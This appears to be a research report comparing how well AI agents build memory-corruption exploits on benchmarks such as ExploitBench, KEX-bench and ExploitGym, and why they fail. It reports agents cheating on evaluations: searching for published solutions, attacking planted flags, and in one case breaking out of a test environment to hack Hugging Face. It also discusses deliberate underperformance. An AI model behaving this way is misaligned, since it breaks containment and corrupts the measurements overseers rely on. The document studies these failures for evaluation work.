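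Testers can't assume that a task is unsolvable just because nobody has solved it. In KEX-bench, all 11 combinations of model and scaffold failed the same six Linux tasks without a PoC, but agents solved most of the six when given one. It is safer to use bugs with a known exploit. Some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks use such bugs, taken from kernelCTF, a Google collection of exploitable Linux bugs with working exploits and write-ups. However, the write-ups may be in a model's training data.

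### Cheating and unintended solutions

Impossible tasks may also encourage cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber task that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure and set off a security alert. In a more serious case, an OpenAI model working on ExploitGym broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *Brief notes* post suggests the model may have recognised that some of its tasks were impossible.

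OpenAI later planted extra flags in the test equipment around a set of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether models would go after them. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task in 1.3% of runs.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester built it. Cheating does not have to be deliberate, and NIST explains that the measurement suffers whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

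Estimates of how often agents cheat vary widely. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string. They gave the agents web search and, in the baseline condition, no instruction against cheating. On average, the models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. Of the passes, 37.1% involved cheating, mostly through searches for published solutions. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks and solved two of them honestly.

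Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in only 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. Part of the difference arises because their figure is a share of all runs, while the 37.1% is a share of passes only. As a share of all runs, the Dreadnode figure is about 15%, still some fifty times higher. Much of the rest may be because CAISI tested older models. Its only cases were three by GPT-5 and one by o3. The Dreadnode agents also had dedicated search tools, and the audit counted a search for a puzzle's solution as cheating even without proof that the agent used what it found. Hamin and Edelman describe their figure as a lower bound.

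How often a single model tries to cheat depends on the test. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks in the Dreadnode baseline but in 14.1% of AISI's runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

None of the 23 Dreadnode tasks involved memory corruption, so the 37.1% does not apply to exploit tests. KEX-bench disables web search, and OpenAI ran ExploitGym offline. A more relevant result comes from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which uses publicly known vulnerabilities. In at least 4.8% of logs, the agent got credit for an exploit when it had only crashed the server by overloading it.

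A cheated pass is better treated as missing data than as a success or a failure, and the tester should repeat the run after closing the shortcut. When the Dreadnode testers added a plain instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, Claude Opus 4.8's honest solves rose from 8 to 20, so it could have solved many of the baseline tasks without cheating.

In ExploitGym, many agents took control of the target through a bug other than the assigned one. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the assigned bug for only 120 of them, and Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 but used the assigned bug for only 157. Usually the agent had come across a more powerful flaw near the assigned one. These runs are failures under ExploitGym's rules. But unlike an agent that downloads an answer, one that takes over a program through another memory bug has shown much of the skill being tested, even if it might have failed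 on the assigned bug.

ExploitBench is more lenient. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, so it recalled a different public bug and used that one to run its own code. OpenAI reports this as a sign that the model's perfect score may be inflated. It also means the score does not prove that all 41 bugs are exploitable.

False successes can lead testers to the wrong explanation for earlier failures. If a tester adds web search to a scaffold and the score rises, weak scaffolding seems to have caused the earlier failures, but the agent may only have found a published solution. A bigger budget gives an agent more time to find shortcuts, and the tester may mistake the higher score for evidence of under-elicitation. Kouremetis and colleagues found that agents began cheating at almost any point in a run, with the median start 42% of the way through.

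### Sorting runs by their transcripts

A transcript is the full log of a run, with the model's messages, its commands and their output. Refusals, filter blocks and early stops are easy to recognise in it, though the reason for an early stop may not be clear. Unsolvable tasks are harder to spot, because an agent's failure at an impossible task can look just like failure at a hard one.

Reading every transcript by hand is rarely practical. The Dreadnode transcripts contain about 168,000 messages. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. If 0.3% of runs contain cheating, a reviewer who reads 100 runs at random has a 74% chance of finding none.

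Kouremetis and colleagues therefore used an AI judge to read each transcript and a program to search for suspicious commands and queries. The judge then reviewed any cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled those that remained. The program was necessary because the judge tended to miss signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 models tested, and it had the second-lowest cheating rate. That may be a coincidence, and the other checks reduce the risk of bias, but a judge from outside the test would have been better.

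Several of the rules require judgement. The Dreadnode audit allows an agent to search for a general attack technique but not for the name of the competition a puzzle came from. An agent may read a flag through an exploit it sends to the target, but not by searching its own machine. The use of remembered public exploits is harder to classify. ExploitGym's judges are supposed to reject an agent that reproduces a known public exploit, but they may not be able to tell from a transcript whether the agent remembered an idea or worked it out.

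Why an agent stopped is the most subjective question. ExploitGym's two AI judges agreed on 294 of 313 successful runs, but they only had to decide which bug the agent had used. A model's own account of its motives is less dependable. AISI found that models often wrote no reasoning about their cheating and, when asked later, called it wrong less than half the time. An agent's statement that a bug is "not exploitable" could be a considered judgment, an excuse to finish or a polite refusal. A model may also underperform on purpose, and reviewers may be unable to tell this from an honest failure.

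CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends building and checking transcript scanners in repeated rounds. Testers could also have two people label failed runs independently, as Wang and colleagues did for a sample of successful runs. Testers could use separate labels for how far the agent got and why it stopped, and publish how often the two people agreed.

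## Missing skill: the case that models cannot reason about memory

After a tester removes refusals, impossible tasks and cheating, many ordinary failures remain. The most direct explanation is that the model can't do the required reasoning. Lee and Brumley argue this in detail in ExploitBench, where eight public models often triggered bugs in V8 but almost never got past its sandbox. Lee and Brumley conclude that the models were limited by their reasoning rather than by the number of turns. Their results show a large difference between models but are weaker evidence of its cause.

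### What the skill consists of

Besides working out the memory layout, an exploit developer has to track when the program discards each object and what then fills its slot. If a compiler rewrites the code while it runs, they also need to know what the machine code does, which may differ from what the source suggests. The developer has to infer much of this. For example, the allocator, the part of a system that hands out memory, doesn't normally print its record of free slots.

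In one successful run from the KEX-bench transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the layouts of kernel objects, calculated how many requests would fill a 4,096-byte buffer to one byte short of its limit, and wrote a debugger script to find an address that the kernel doesn't normally reveal. It used 174 of its 200 tool calls.

In one failed run, Claude Opus 4.6 showed only part of the skill. The bug made the Linux firewall code keep using an element after freeing it. The agent triggered the bug reliably and correctly worked out some details of the memory allocator. To leak an address, it then had to fill the freed slot with an object that the firewall code would accept as an element. It tried several objects of the right size, but none had the right internal format. Jang and colleagues conclude that the agent matched the size of the slot but not the rules of the code that used it. However,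 the run ended because the agent had used all 200 calls, so a larger budget might have helped. No other combination of model and scaffold solved this task, even with a PoC.

A direct test of memory reasoning would leave out the agent. The tester would show the model a short program and a list of requests, then ask which object occupies a given slot at some point in the list. A wrong answer couldn't be due to a bad debugger or a turn limit.

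SRE-Bench comes fairly close to measuring one part of the skill, since it tests whether a model can work out the core logic of a compiled program without the source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four, which left almost a third unsolved. Claude Opus 5 scored 12.5%, although it scored 70% on ExploitBench, where agents do get the source. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic blocks binary-based vulnerability scanning in Opus 5, so some of its failures on SRE-Bench may be refusals. Even a high score doesn't show that a model can track a program's memory, since it can understand what the program does without that ability.

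### Lee and Brumley's argument

The table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model earned at least one flag of each kind in three attempts, using the plain loop without coaching.

| | Triggered the bug | Primitive inside the sandbox | General primitive | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
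| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview was not available to the public at the time. The other eight models were. Lee and Brumley argue from these results roughly as follows:

1. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 bugs with the same loop and the same 300 turns, so neither the test nor the budget made the task impossible.
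2. Failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. If the budget were the problem, they would cluster at the limit.
3. Each step up the ladder costs roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, which they consider consistent with a limit of reasoning.
4. Public models built primitives from bugs in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript, but not from bugs in the just-in-time compiler, which are harder to reason about.

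They conclude that a limit of reasoning explains the failures better than a limit of budget.

### One model's success

Mythos Preview built 18 exploits, so the task is possible, but that doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 fails at it. Opus 4.7 might be unable to do the reasoning, might need 900 turns, or might lose track of its work in a plain loop that works well enough for Mythos Preview. Lee and Brumley never varied the turn limit, so they can't say whether more turns would have helped.

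The loop and the turn limit were the same for every model, so the difference in results must come from the models. But besides reasoning, models differ in how much they do in a turn, how long they continue before stopping and how well they handle a long record. Spending also differed under the same turn limit. A Mythos Preview run cost about $204 on average and an Opus 4.7 run about $30, so three Mythos Preview runs cost about as much as 20 Opus 4.7 runs.

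Mythos Preview also had more trouble at the sandbox than Lee and Brumley's description suggests. In their table, it got a primitive inside the sandbox on 35 bugs and a general one on 21 of those, or 60%. Counted by run, the rate was lower, at 41 of 99. Lee and Brumley write that the chance of this step succeeding was essentially 1, but they get that figure by looking only at the 21 bugs on which it had already succeeded. Mythos Preview's largest loss after triggering a bug came at this step, which is also where GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 stopped. This suggests that Mythos Preview is a much better model facing the same obstacle.

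Some of the model's failures were also not due to a lack of skill. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic report that it exploited 21 bugs across the plain and coached runs combined. It failed to exploit three of these in three plain attempts but succeeded in the coached runs, perhaps only because it had three more tries.

GPT-5.5 is a counterexample to the missing-skill explanation on at least one bug. In one of its three plain runs, it could read and write anywhere in the process and redirect execution, and it missed only the final flag, for running its own code. In their conclusion, Lee and Brumley give both one and two as the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, while their table shows two. They also write that six public models built primitives inside the sandbox, but they list five, which matches the table.

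The two accounts also disagree about who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley state that Anthropic provided credits but had no involvement in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and passed the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Grading was automatic, so who ran the tests probably made little difference to the scores, but the comparison between Mythos Preview and everything else depends on the Claude runs.

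### Runs that end before the limit

Lee and Brumley describe the spread of unused turns in words but don't give the distribution. They have published the transcripts for the public models, so anyone could count the unused turns in those runs. KEX-bench has a similar pattern. Among its failed runs with a PoC, only 8.7% on Linux and 15.5% on Windows used at least 90% of their calls.

This is reasonable evidence that most runs didn't fail simply because the tester cut them off, but it doesn't show that the models had reached the limit of their reasoning. A model that tends to quit early will leave turns unused whether or not it could have built the exploit. Lee and Brumley added the coached runs because they knew some models quit early, even though the standard prompt told them not to give up. When coached to keep going, GPT-5.5 built a primitive inside the sandbox from 22 bugs, up from 13,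 but it still never reached code execution. Stopping early had evidently hidden some of its ability, though perhaps not the ability to complete an exploit.

A model may also stop because it has lost track of what it was doing. The plain setup had no context management, and the loop cut all tool output to 2,000 characters. Lee and Brumley find it especially interesting that failures didn't cluster at the turn limit under these conditions. But a cluttered record could make a model give up before it runs out of turns, and that failure would be due to weak scaffolding.

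The main gap in the argument is that it compares only two explanations, poor reasoning about memory and too small a budget, so evidence against the budget explanation counts in favour of poor reasoning. The same evidence also makes weak scaffolding more likely. Lee and Brumley do test other setups, but they test the maker's own scaffold with only one model.

### The cost of each step

The claim of tenfold growth doesn't match Lee and Brumley's own numbers. They write that on the bugs Mythos Preview exploited, it reached the patched code and its first primitives within about 40 turns, could read and write inside the sandbox by turn 60, and finished between turns 110 and 200. Across all its runs, it took an average of 63 turns to reach the first coverage flag, 139 to reach the first primitive inside the sandbox and 206 to reach the first general one. In seconds, the averages roughly double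 from tier to tier. Tenfold growth would barely have been possible within 300 turns, because the first of the three steps would have had to take fewer than three turns.

Even if the claim were true, it would support the opposite conclusion. A model that could take the next step, but needed ten times as many turns to do so, would reach the turn limit and fail.

The slower growth in the tables is also consistent with a budget problem. Sonnet 4.6 built its first primitive inside the sandbox at turn 172 on average, and GLM-5.1 at turn 192. Mythos Preview's average for the next tier is 67 turns later than its average for this one. If Sonnet 4.6 or GLM-5.1 needed twice as long for that step, a typical run would reach the 300-turn limit first. This calculation is rough because each average covers only the runs that reached the tier. A budget problem also doesn't easily explain the runs that stopped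 well short of 300 turns, but some of the runs that got furthest may have needed more time.

### WebAssembly and the just-in-time compiler

The best of the four premises is that results differ by type of bug. With a typical WebAssembly bug, the relevant code is in one place, there are few rules, and the route to a primitive is short. With a just-in-time compiler bug, the agent has to follow the code through several rounds of optimisation and predict when the engine will switch from interpreting a function to compiling it. Lee and Brumley report that several public models got primitives from WebAssembly bugs, but none got them from compiler bugs. This is the result one would expect if models can't follow hidden state through many steps.

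There are other reasons to expect it, though. The short route in WebAssembly is also documented, and Lee and Brumley saw agents use techniques they remembered from training, so the models may have known more about WebAssembly exploits without reasoning any better about them. A longer route also takes more turns.

Compiler bugs also give an agent less feedback. They rarely cause a crash, so an agent can be close to a primitive and see no sign of it. Jang and colleagues found something similar in kernels, where agents failed more often when memory layout, timing or a long setup hid their progress. Better tools could reveal some of that progress, in which case weak scaffolding would explain part of the difference.

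Lee and Brumley add that the type of bug hardly mattered for Mythos Preview, since its 18 exploits included six from WebAssembly, three from what they call the compiler family and nine from an older group. But only one of the three compiler-family bugs, in Maglev, is clearly in a just-in-time compiler. The other two are in Ignition, which is V8's interpreter, and explicit resource management, which is a JavaScript language feature. The older group may contain more compiler bugs, but the evidence that Mythos Preview had mastered them is weaker than the count of three suggests.

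A single case gives better evidence of Mythos Preview's reasoning. All the publicly known exploits for one V8 bug depended on luck, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee had once privately discussed the same plan with the developer of an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. There was no public account of the technique for the model to draw on.

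### Crashes and primitives in two kernels

KEX-bench allows a more direct comparison, because Jang and colleagues counted both crashes and finished primitives. These are the results for four models on the 25 Linux tasks without a PoC, each in its maker's own scaffold:

| | Crashed the kernel | Built the primitive | Primitives per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 7 | 47% |
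| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17 | 3 | 18% |

The crash column includes the successful runs and faults that may not come from the assigned bug. Across all 11 combinations of model and scaffold, 101 Linux runs produced a crash and 34 produced a primitive. On Windows, only 18 runs produced a crash and 3 produced a primitive, so agents there mostly failed before causing a crash.

The models that crash the kernel most often don't build the most primitives. GPT-5.3-Codex crashed the kernel on two more tasks than Sonnet 4.6 but built fewer than half as many primitives. With one attempt per task, some of this is luck, but the difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex is too large for luck to be a likely explanation. The models therefore differ in something besides their ability to trigger bugs. That could partly be their scaffolds, since the Claude models ran in Claude Code and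 the GPT models in Codex.

A side experiment hints at what that something is. Jang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 complete, working exploits for Linux bugs and asked it to extract single primitives that their verifiers would accept. People had already chosen 20 such primitives from 16 of the bugs. The agent produced 9 of these, plus 7 others that also passed. It matched 7 of the 12 that leaked addresses or redirected execution, but only 2 of the 8 that read or wrote heap memory.

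In this experiment, the agent had far more information than in any of the benchmarks, but it still struggled with the tasks that depend most on object sizes, lifetimes and the order in which slots are reused. Jang and colleagues think the main problem was choosing the target, because the agent tended to commit to a primitive without estimating how hard it would be. They also blame broken environments and the agent's habit of giving subagents too narrow a brief, so this experiment doesn't measure reasoning alone either.

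### The Firefox exploits

Anthropic saw a similar divide in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found a set of crashes in version 147 of the browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, according to *Firefox 147*, part of an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card. Jang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of 181 working exploits for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic then turned the exercise into a formal test. The model gets 50 groups of crashes and a stripped-down Firefox without the process sandbox, and it has to write an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. Every model starts with the crashes, so its failures come in turning them into a working exploit. According to *Section 3* of the same summary, Mythos Preview succeeded 84.0% of the time, including 72.4% with full code execution. Opus 4.6 succeeded 15.2% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded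 4.4% of the time.

However, almost every successful run used the same two favourable bugs. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still had some success in 85.2% of cases, but full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. With the other bugs, it usually got partway and stopped, much as weaker models do in ExploitBench.

Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 4.4% to 12.0% without the two bugs. It may have recognised them as the most promising but been unable to exploit them. If so, its original score partly reflects where it spent its effort, and understates what it could do with the other crashes.

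### The models that came next

The failure that Lee and Brumley reported in May 2026 had largely disappeared from their test by September. OpenAI reports scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5, and the website LLM Stats lists Claude Fable 5 at 78%.

These scores are probably average shares of the 16 flags, so they aren't directly comparable with a count of 18 bugs out of 41. A model can earn only nine of the flags without getting past the sandbox, and earning all nine on every bug but no others would give a score of 56%. To average 78.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol must have earned flags beyond the sandbox on at least 21 of the 41 bugs. By the same arithmetic, Opus 5 must have done so on at least 13. In the plain runs in May, the best public model did so on two.

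ExploitGym scores also rose, from 17.5% for Mythos Preview to 22.0% for Opus 5, 28.4% for Fable 5, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Fable 5.1.

This rules out the strongest version of the missing-skill explanation, that language models in general can't reason about memory. The models of early 2026 may still have lacked the skill, which is the possibility that matters for testing. Training could have supplied it since, but a new model may also work more efficiently, persist for longer or remember more published exploits. OpenAI reports that Astra used far fewer output tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol in its exploit tests. It also reports each model's best score at any reasoning setting, so the effective budget may have changed along with the model.

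Memory of published exploits seems to have helped the models on the public V8 bugs. On OpenAI's version of the test with 20 V8 bugs from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. The newer bugs may simply be harder, and the turn limit may have lowered the scores, but doubling GPT-5.6 Sol's score would still give only 11%, compared with 78.5% on the public bugs. Much of the apparent new ability to exploit V8 bugs did not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

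The same figures also provide some of the better evidence that exploiting bugs is a separate skill from triggering them. Lee and Brumley describe SEC-Bench Pro as a test of whether a model can trigger bugs in V8 and in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 85.4% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.1%, so the two are nearly equal at triggering bugs. But when the task was to exploit recent V8 bugs, Astra scored seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during those runs, and it can't have remembered exploits for those.

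The history of Mythos Preview also supports the missing-skill explanation. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an early checkpoint of the model was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version released to Anthropic's partners in April was far ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend (range 3 to 13 months). Further training presumably explains the difference, though testers didn't run both checkpoints on all the same benchmarks.

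Claude Opus 5 is the closest thing to a natural experiment. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says it avoided training the model directly on offensive cyber tasks. That could explain why it is worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting bugs but nearly as good at finding them. More time doesn't seem to close the gap. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour budget but falls behind with six hours. On the Firefox test, it had almost as many partial successes as Mythos 5 but clearly fewer full ones.

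Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may differ in other ways, including size. But this pattern would be surprising if finding a bug and exploiting it took the same skill, or if a short budget were the whole problem. It fits better with a skill that a model can largely lack even when it is strong at related tasks, and that developers can train into a model within months.

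## Weak scaffolding: the case that tools and context hold models back

A model can work only with the information its scaffold gives it. If an agent isn't shown the memory it has corrupted, or loses an address it found an hour earlier, it may fail at a step it could otherwise have worked out. Testers who changed the scaffold but kept the same model have seen large gains in some cases and none in others. However, most of their tests go no further than crashing the program. Only KEX-bench and ExploitBench compare scaffolds on exploit primitives in real software.

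### How a scaffold can cause a failure

The most obvious problem is that the agent can see only a little memory at a time. ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley) gives the agent a debugger in its plain loop but cuts each output to 2,000 characters. A 4,096-byte block of memory takes at least 8,192 characters to print in hexadecimal, so the agent needs at least five calls to see all of it. It could write a script that prints only the relevant part, but it would have to know beforehand which part that is.

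A scaffold can also lose information when it divides up the work. When Jang and colleagues had an agent extract primitives from finished exploits, it described one Linux bug as an address leak when handing it to a subagent (a second copy of the model with its own instructions). Human analysts had judged the bug better suited to reading and writing heap memory. The agent spent most of its budget on that bug trying to get the timing right and never reached a checker.

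Feedback matters because memory corruption is often silent. A kernel may keep running after a bad write and crash much later in unrelated code, which gives the agent very little information. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by building its test kernels with an error detector that reports corruption as soon as it happens.

ExploitBench awards a flag only when the agent calls the grading tool, so a primitive that works in a trial run earns nothing if the agent never submits it. A scaffold that lets the agent keep reading source code until its turns run out can therefore leave it with a score of zero despite partial success.

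### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that included memory-corruption puzzles in small artificial programs. The model received a program's source code and had to answer with a single input string. It could not run the program or write out any reasoning. Scores were low, and Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

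Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. They built a scaffold called Naptime, which gave the model a source-code browser, a Python interpreter for producing exact bytes, a debugger, and a reporting tool that sent finished answers to an automatic check. The model could make up to 20 independent attempts of up to 16 steps each.

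In one group of puzzles, the model had to overflow a buffer so that the program printed a score it could never print in normal use. GPT-4 Turbo's benchmark score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to a perfect 1.00, which is the source of Google's headline claim of a twentyfold improvement. That claim compares one attempt with ten or more. With one attempt each, the benchmark score still rose from 0.02 in Glazunov and Brand's rerun of Meta's prompt to 0.71, so most of the gain did not depend on extra attempts. Guessing more often did not make up for the lack of tools either, since 20 one-line answers reached only 0.20, all of it partial credit, although a single 16-step attempt does use more tokens than a one-line answer.

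The other group of puzzles required only a crash, and here the gain was smaller than it first looked. Google announced a top score of 0.76, up from 0.24. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the programs had an easy crash that nobody had intended, and without it GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55. They had also added an error detector to make crashes register reliably. That alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt from 0.12 to 0.26. With the detector on and the easy crash removed, its scores were:

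| | 1 attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Changing only the scaffold added 0.06 to the score, and allowing 20 attempts with the old scaffold also added 0.06. Changing both added 0.29. Both scaffolding and budget were lacking, and a tester who tried one change at a time would have missed most of the gain. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime on a single attempt (0.22 against 0.27) but much better with 20 attempts (0.58 against 0.32).

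Very small changes sometimes mattered. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 0.26 on the overflow puzzles after 20 attempts in Naptime. Naptime's prompt, like Meta's before it, didn't mention that the model needed to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, the score rose to 0.72, which suggests the first score had greatly understated the model's ability.

But they also found that a scaffold can be too hard for a model to use. To use Naptime, the model had to request source code, write valid Python, run the program and report the result, all within one attempt. Smaller models often failed at one of these steps.

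Google's next version, Big Sleep, moved from puzzles to real software. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* describes how the system, built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an unknown memory bug in the SQLite database in time for the developers to fix it before release. According to Jang and colleagues, 150 processor-hours of fuzzing had missed that bug. The result doesn't show whether Big Sleep could have exploited it.

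Naptime's main changes have since become standard. All three exploit tests of 2026 let the agent run code, look at the result and try again, so better scaffolding will probably not produce another gain as large as the one from 0.02 to 0.71. It is still unclear how much a good scaffold adds over an ordinary one.

### One model in two scaffolds

KEX-bench has the best-controlled evidence on whether scaffolding holds models back in building exploit primitives. Jang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, with the same prompt, debugging tools, tasks and limit on tool calls.

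| | Tasks | Solved in Claude Code | Solved in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux without a PoC | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| Linux with a PoC | 25 | 19 | 10 |
| Windows with a PoC | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 70 | 31 | 20 |

The total counts each Linux task twice, once with a PoC and once without. The comparison excludes the Windows tasks without a PoC because the prompt or the provider differed. Sonnet 4.6 failed all 20 of those Windows tasks in both scaffolds.

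Of the 70 results, 14 were successes in both scaffolds and 33 were failures in both, and these can't show which scaffold is better. On the other 23, only one scaffold succeeded: Claude Code on 17 and OpenCode on 6. If the scaffold made no difference, each of the 23 would be a fair coin toss. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 6:

p = 2 × [C(23,0) + C(23,1) + … + C(23,6)] / 2^23 = 2 × 145,499 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.035

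Here C(23,k) is the number of ways OpenCode could win exactly k of the 23. The factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction.

A split like this would therefore happen by chance about once in 29 comparisons. The evidence is probably a little weaker, because the test assumes the results are independent but the same 25 Linux tasks appear twice.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the Linux tasks with a PoC, where the split was 10 to 1 (p = 0.012). On the other 45 results it was 7 to 5, which could easily be chance. Within the Linux tasks with a PoC, the gap was mostly in one kind of primitive, leaking the kernel's address, which Claude Code did on six of nine tasks and OpenCode on none. On the six tasks that involved taking control of the instruction pointer, OpenCode succeeded on all six and Claude Code on five.

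The Linux gap between Sonnet 4.6's scores of 19 and 10 is unlikely to be luck. When Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on the same 25 tasks with a PoC, it solved between 8 and 13, a spread of 5 compared with Sonnet's 9.

In the logs for the ten Linux tasks with a PoC that only Claude Code solved, OpenCode made 1,800 tool calls and ran 160 candidate programs, while Claude Code made 878 calls and ran 48 programs. Two thirds of OpenCode's calls read or searched files, compared with 45% of Claude Code's. Yet OpenCode reached the final checker on only five of the ten tasks, and six of its runs ended at the call limit.

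Some of this contrast comes from how the tasks were chosen. Jang and colleagues picked these ten because Claude Code had solved them, so its runs must have reached the checker and could stop as soon as they succeeded. The nine address-leak tasks are a somewhat fairer sample because they include Claude Code's failures. On these, the agent in OpenCode ran 141 programs, reached the checker on four tasks and solved none. In Claude Code, it ran 57 programs, reached the checker on seven tasks and solved six.

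Jang and colleagues think that Claude Code was better at turning test runs into submissions, but they say the logs don't prove it. A failure to submit can't be the whole problem, because the agent in OpenCode reached the checker on four of the leak tasks and still failed them. The limit on calls also played a part, and some of the OpenCode runs might have succeeded with 400 calls instead of 200. The same failure could therefore count as weak scaffolding or as under-elicitation.

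The result allows a rough estimate of how many failures a scaffold can cause. Sonnet 4.6 failed 50 tasks in OpenCode but solved 17 of them in Claude Code. Another six tasks were solved only in OpenCode. If luck changed about as many outcomes in each direction, the difference of 11 is the better estimate, and the choice of scaffold explains about a fifth of the OpenCode failures. That share could differ for another company's model, because Claude Code is made for Claude models.

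### Coaching, and the maker's own scaffold

Lee and Brumley tried two changes to ExploitBench's plain loop. In the coached runs, the loop sent the model a message in three situations:

- After 50 turns without a call to the grader, it told the model to submit whatever it had.
- At three quarters of the turn limit, it told the model to settle on the best goal still within reach.
- When the model stopped early, it asked the model to continue.

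With coaching, GPT-5.5 built a primitive inside the V8 sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13 without it, and Kimi K2.6 did so on 3, up from 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8. No other model's count changed by more than two.

Lee and Brumley didn't test the three messages separately, so it isn't clear which one helped GPT-5.5. If the request to continue helped, the main problem was that the model stopped too early. If the reminder to submit helped, GPT-5.5 may already have had some of those primitives and never sent them to the grader. The coached runs also cost more, at $67 on average against $51, so the model may have needed the extra work.

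Gemini's fall is probably weak evidence about the effect of coaching, because the coached runs had about three times as many failures in the connection to the model, which ended them early. With coaching, Gemini reached the patched code on only 29 bugs instead of 40, even though that is the easiest step. Among the bugs where it reached that code, the share with a primitive still fell from 40% to 28%, but lost connections may have cut short some of those runs too.

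Coaching had less effect beyond the sandbox. With coaching, Claude Mythos Preview got a general primitive on 27 bugs, up from 21 in the plain loop, but ran its own code on 16, down from 18. Opus 4.7 got past the sandbox on one bug, up from none, while GPT-5.5 did so on one, down from two. With three attempts per bug, differences of one or two bugs could be chance.

The other change was to run GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own Codex CLI, which manages long records and has its own prompts. There it built primitives inside the sandbox on 20 bugs, and the average run cost $10 instead of $51. On one bug it also ran its own code, the only time any of the eight public models did so. That run cost $17.80, and the bug was the one where GPT-5.5 had missed only the last flag in the plain loop.

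Lee and Brumley conclude that context management saves time and money but isn't what stops models from building exploits. That seems right for escaping the sandbox, which GPT-5.5 still almost never did, but wrong for the primitives inside it, where the count rose by half at a fifth of the price. The lower price also matters to an attacker with a fixed budget, who could make five attempts in Codex for the price of one in the plain loop. The comparison can't separate the effect of context management, because Codex also changed the prompts and tool handling. Lee and Brumley also ran it with only one model.

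### Debuggers and specialised tools

Human exploit developers depend heavily on debuggers. Pu and colleagues tested whether an agent does too, using 100 Linux kernel bugs that people are known to have exploited. They built a specialised scaffold with a debugger, code search and control of a virtual machine, then removed or weakened one part at a time. The agent received the patch for each bug and had to make the kernel crash. The table shows how many bugs it reproduced with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its highest reasoning setting and GPT-5.1 Codex at medium.

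| | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | GPT-5.1 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 56 | 47 |
| No debugger | 55 | 47 |
| Simpler prompt | 50 | 46 |
| No command-line tools for the affected part of the kernel | 46 | 50 |
| No commit message with the patch | 39 | 36 |
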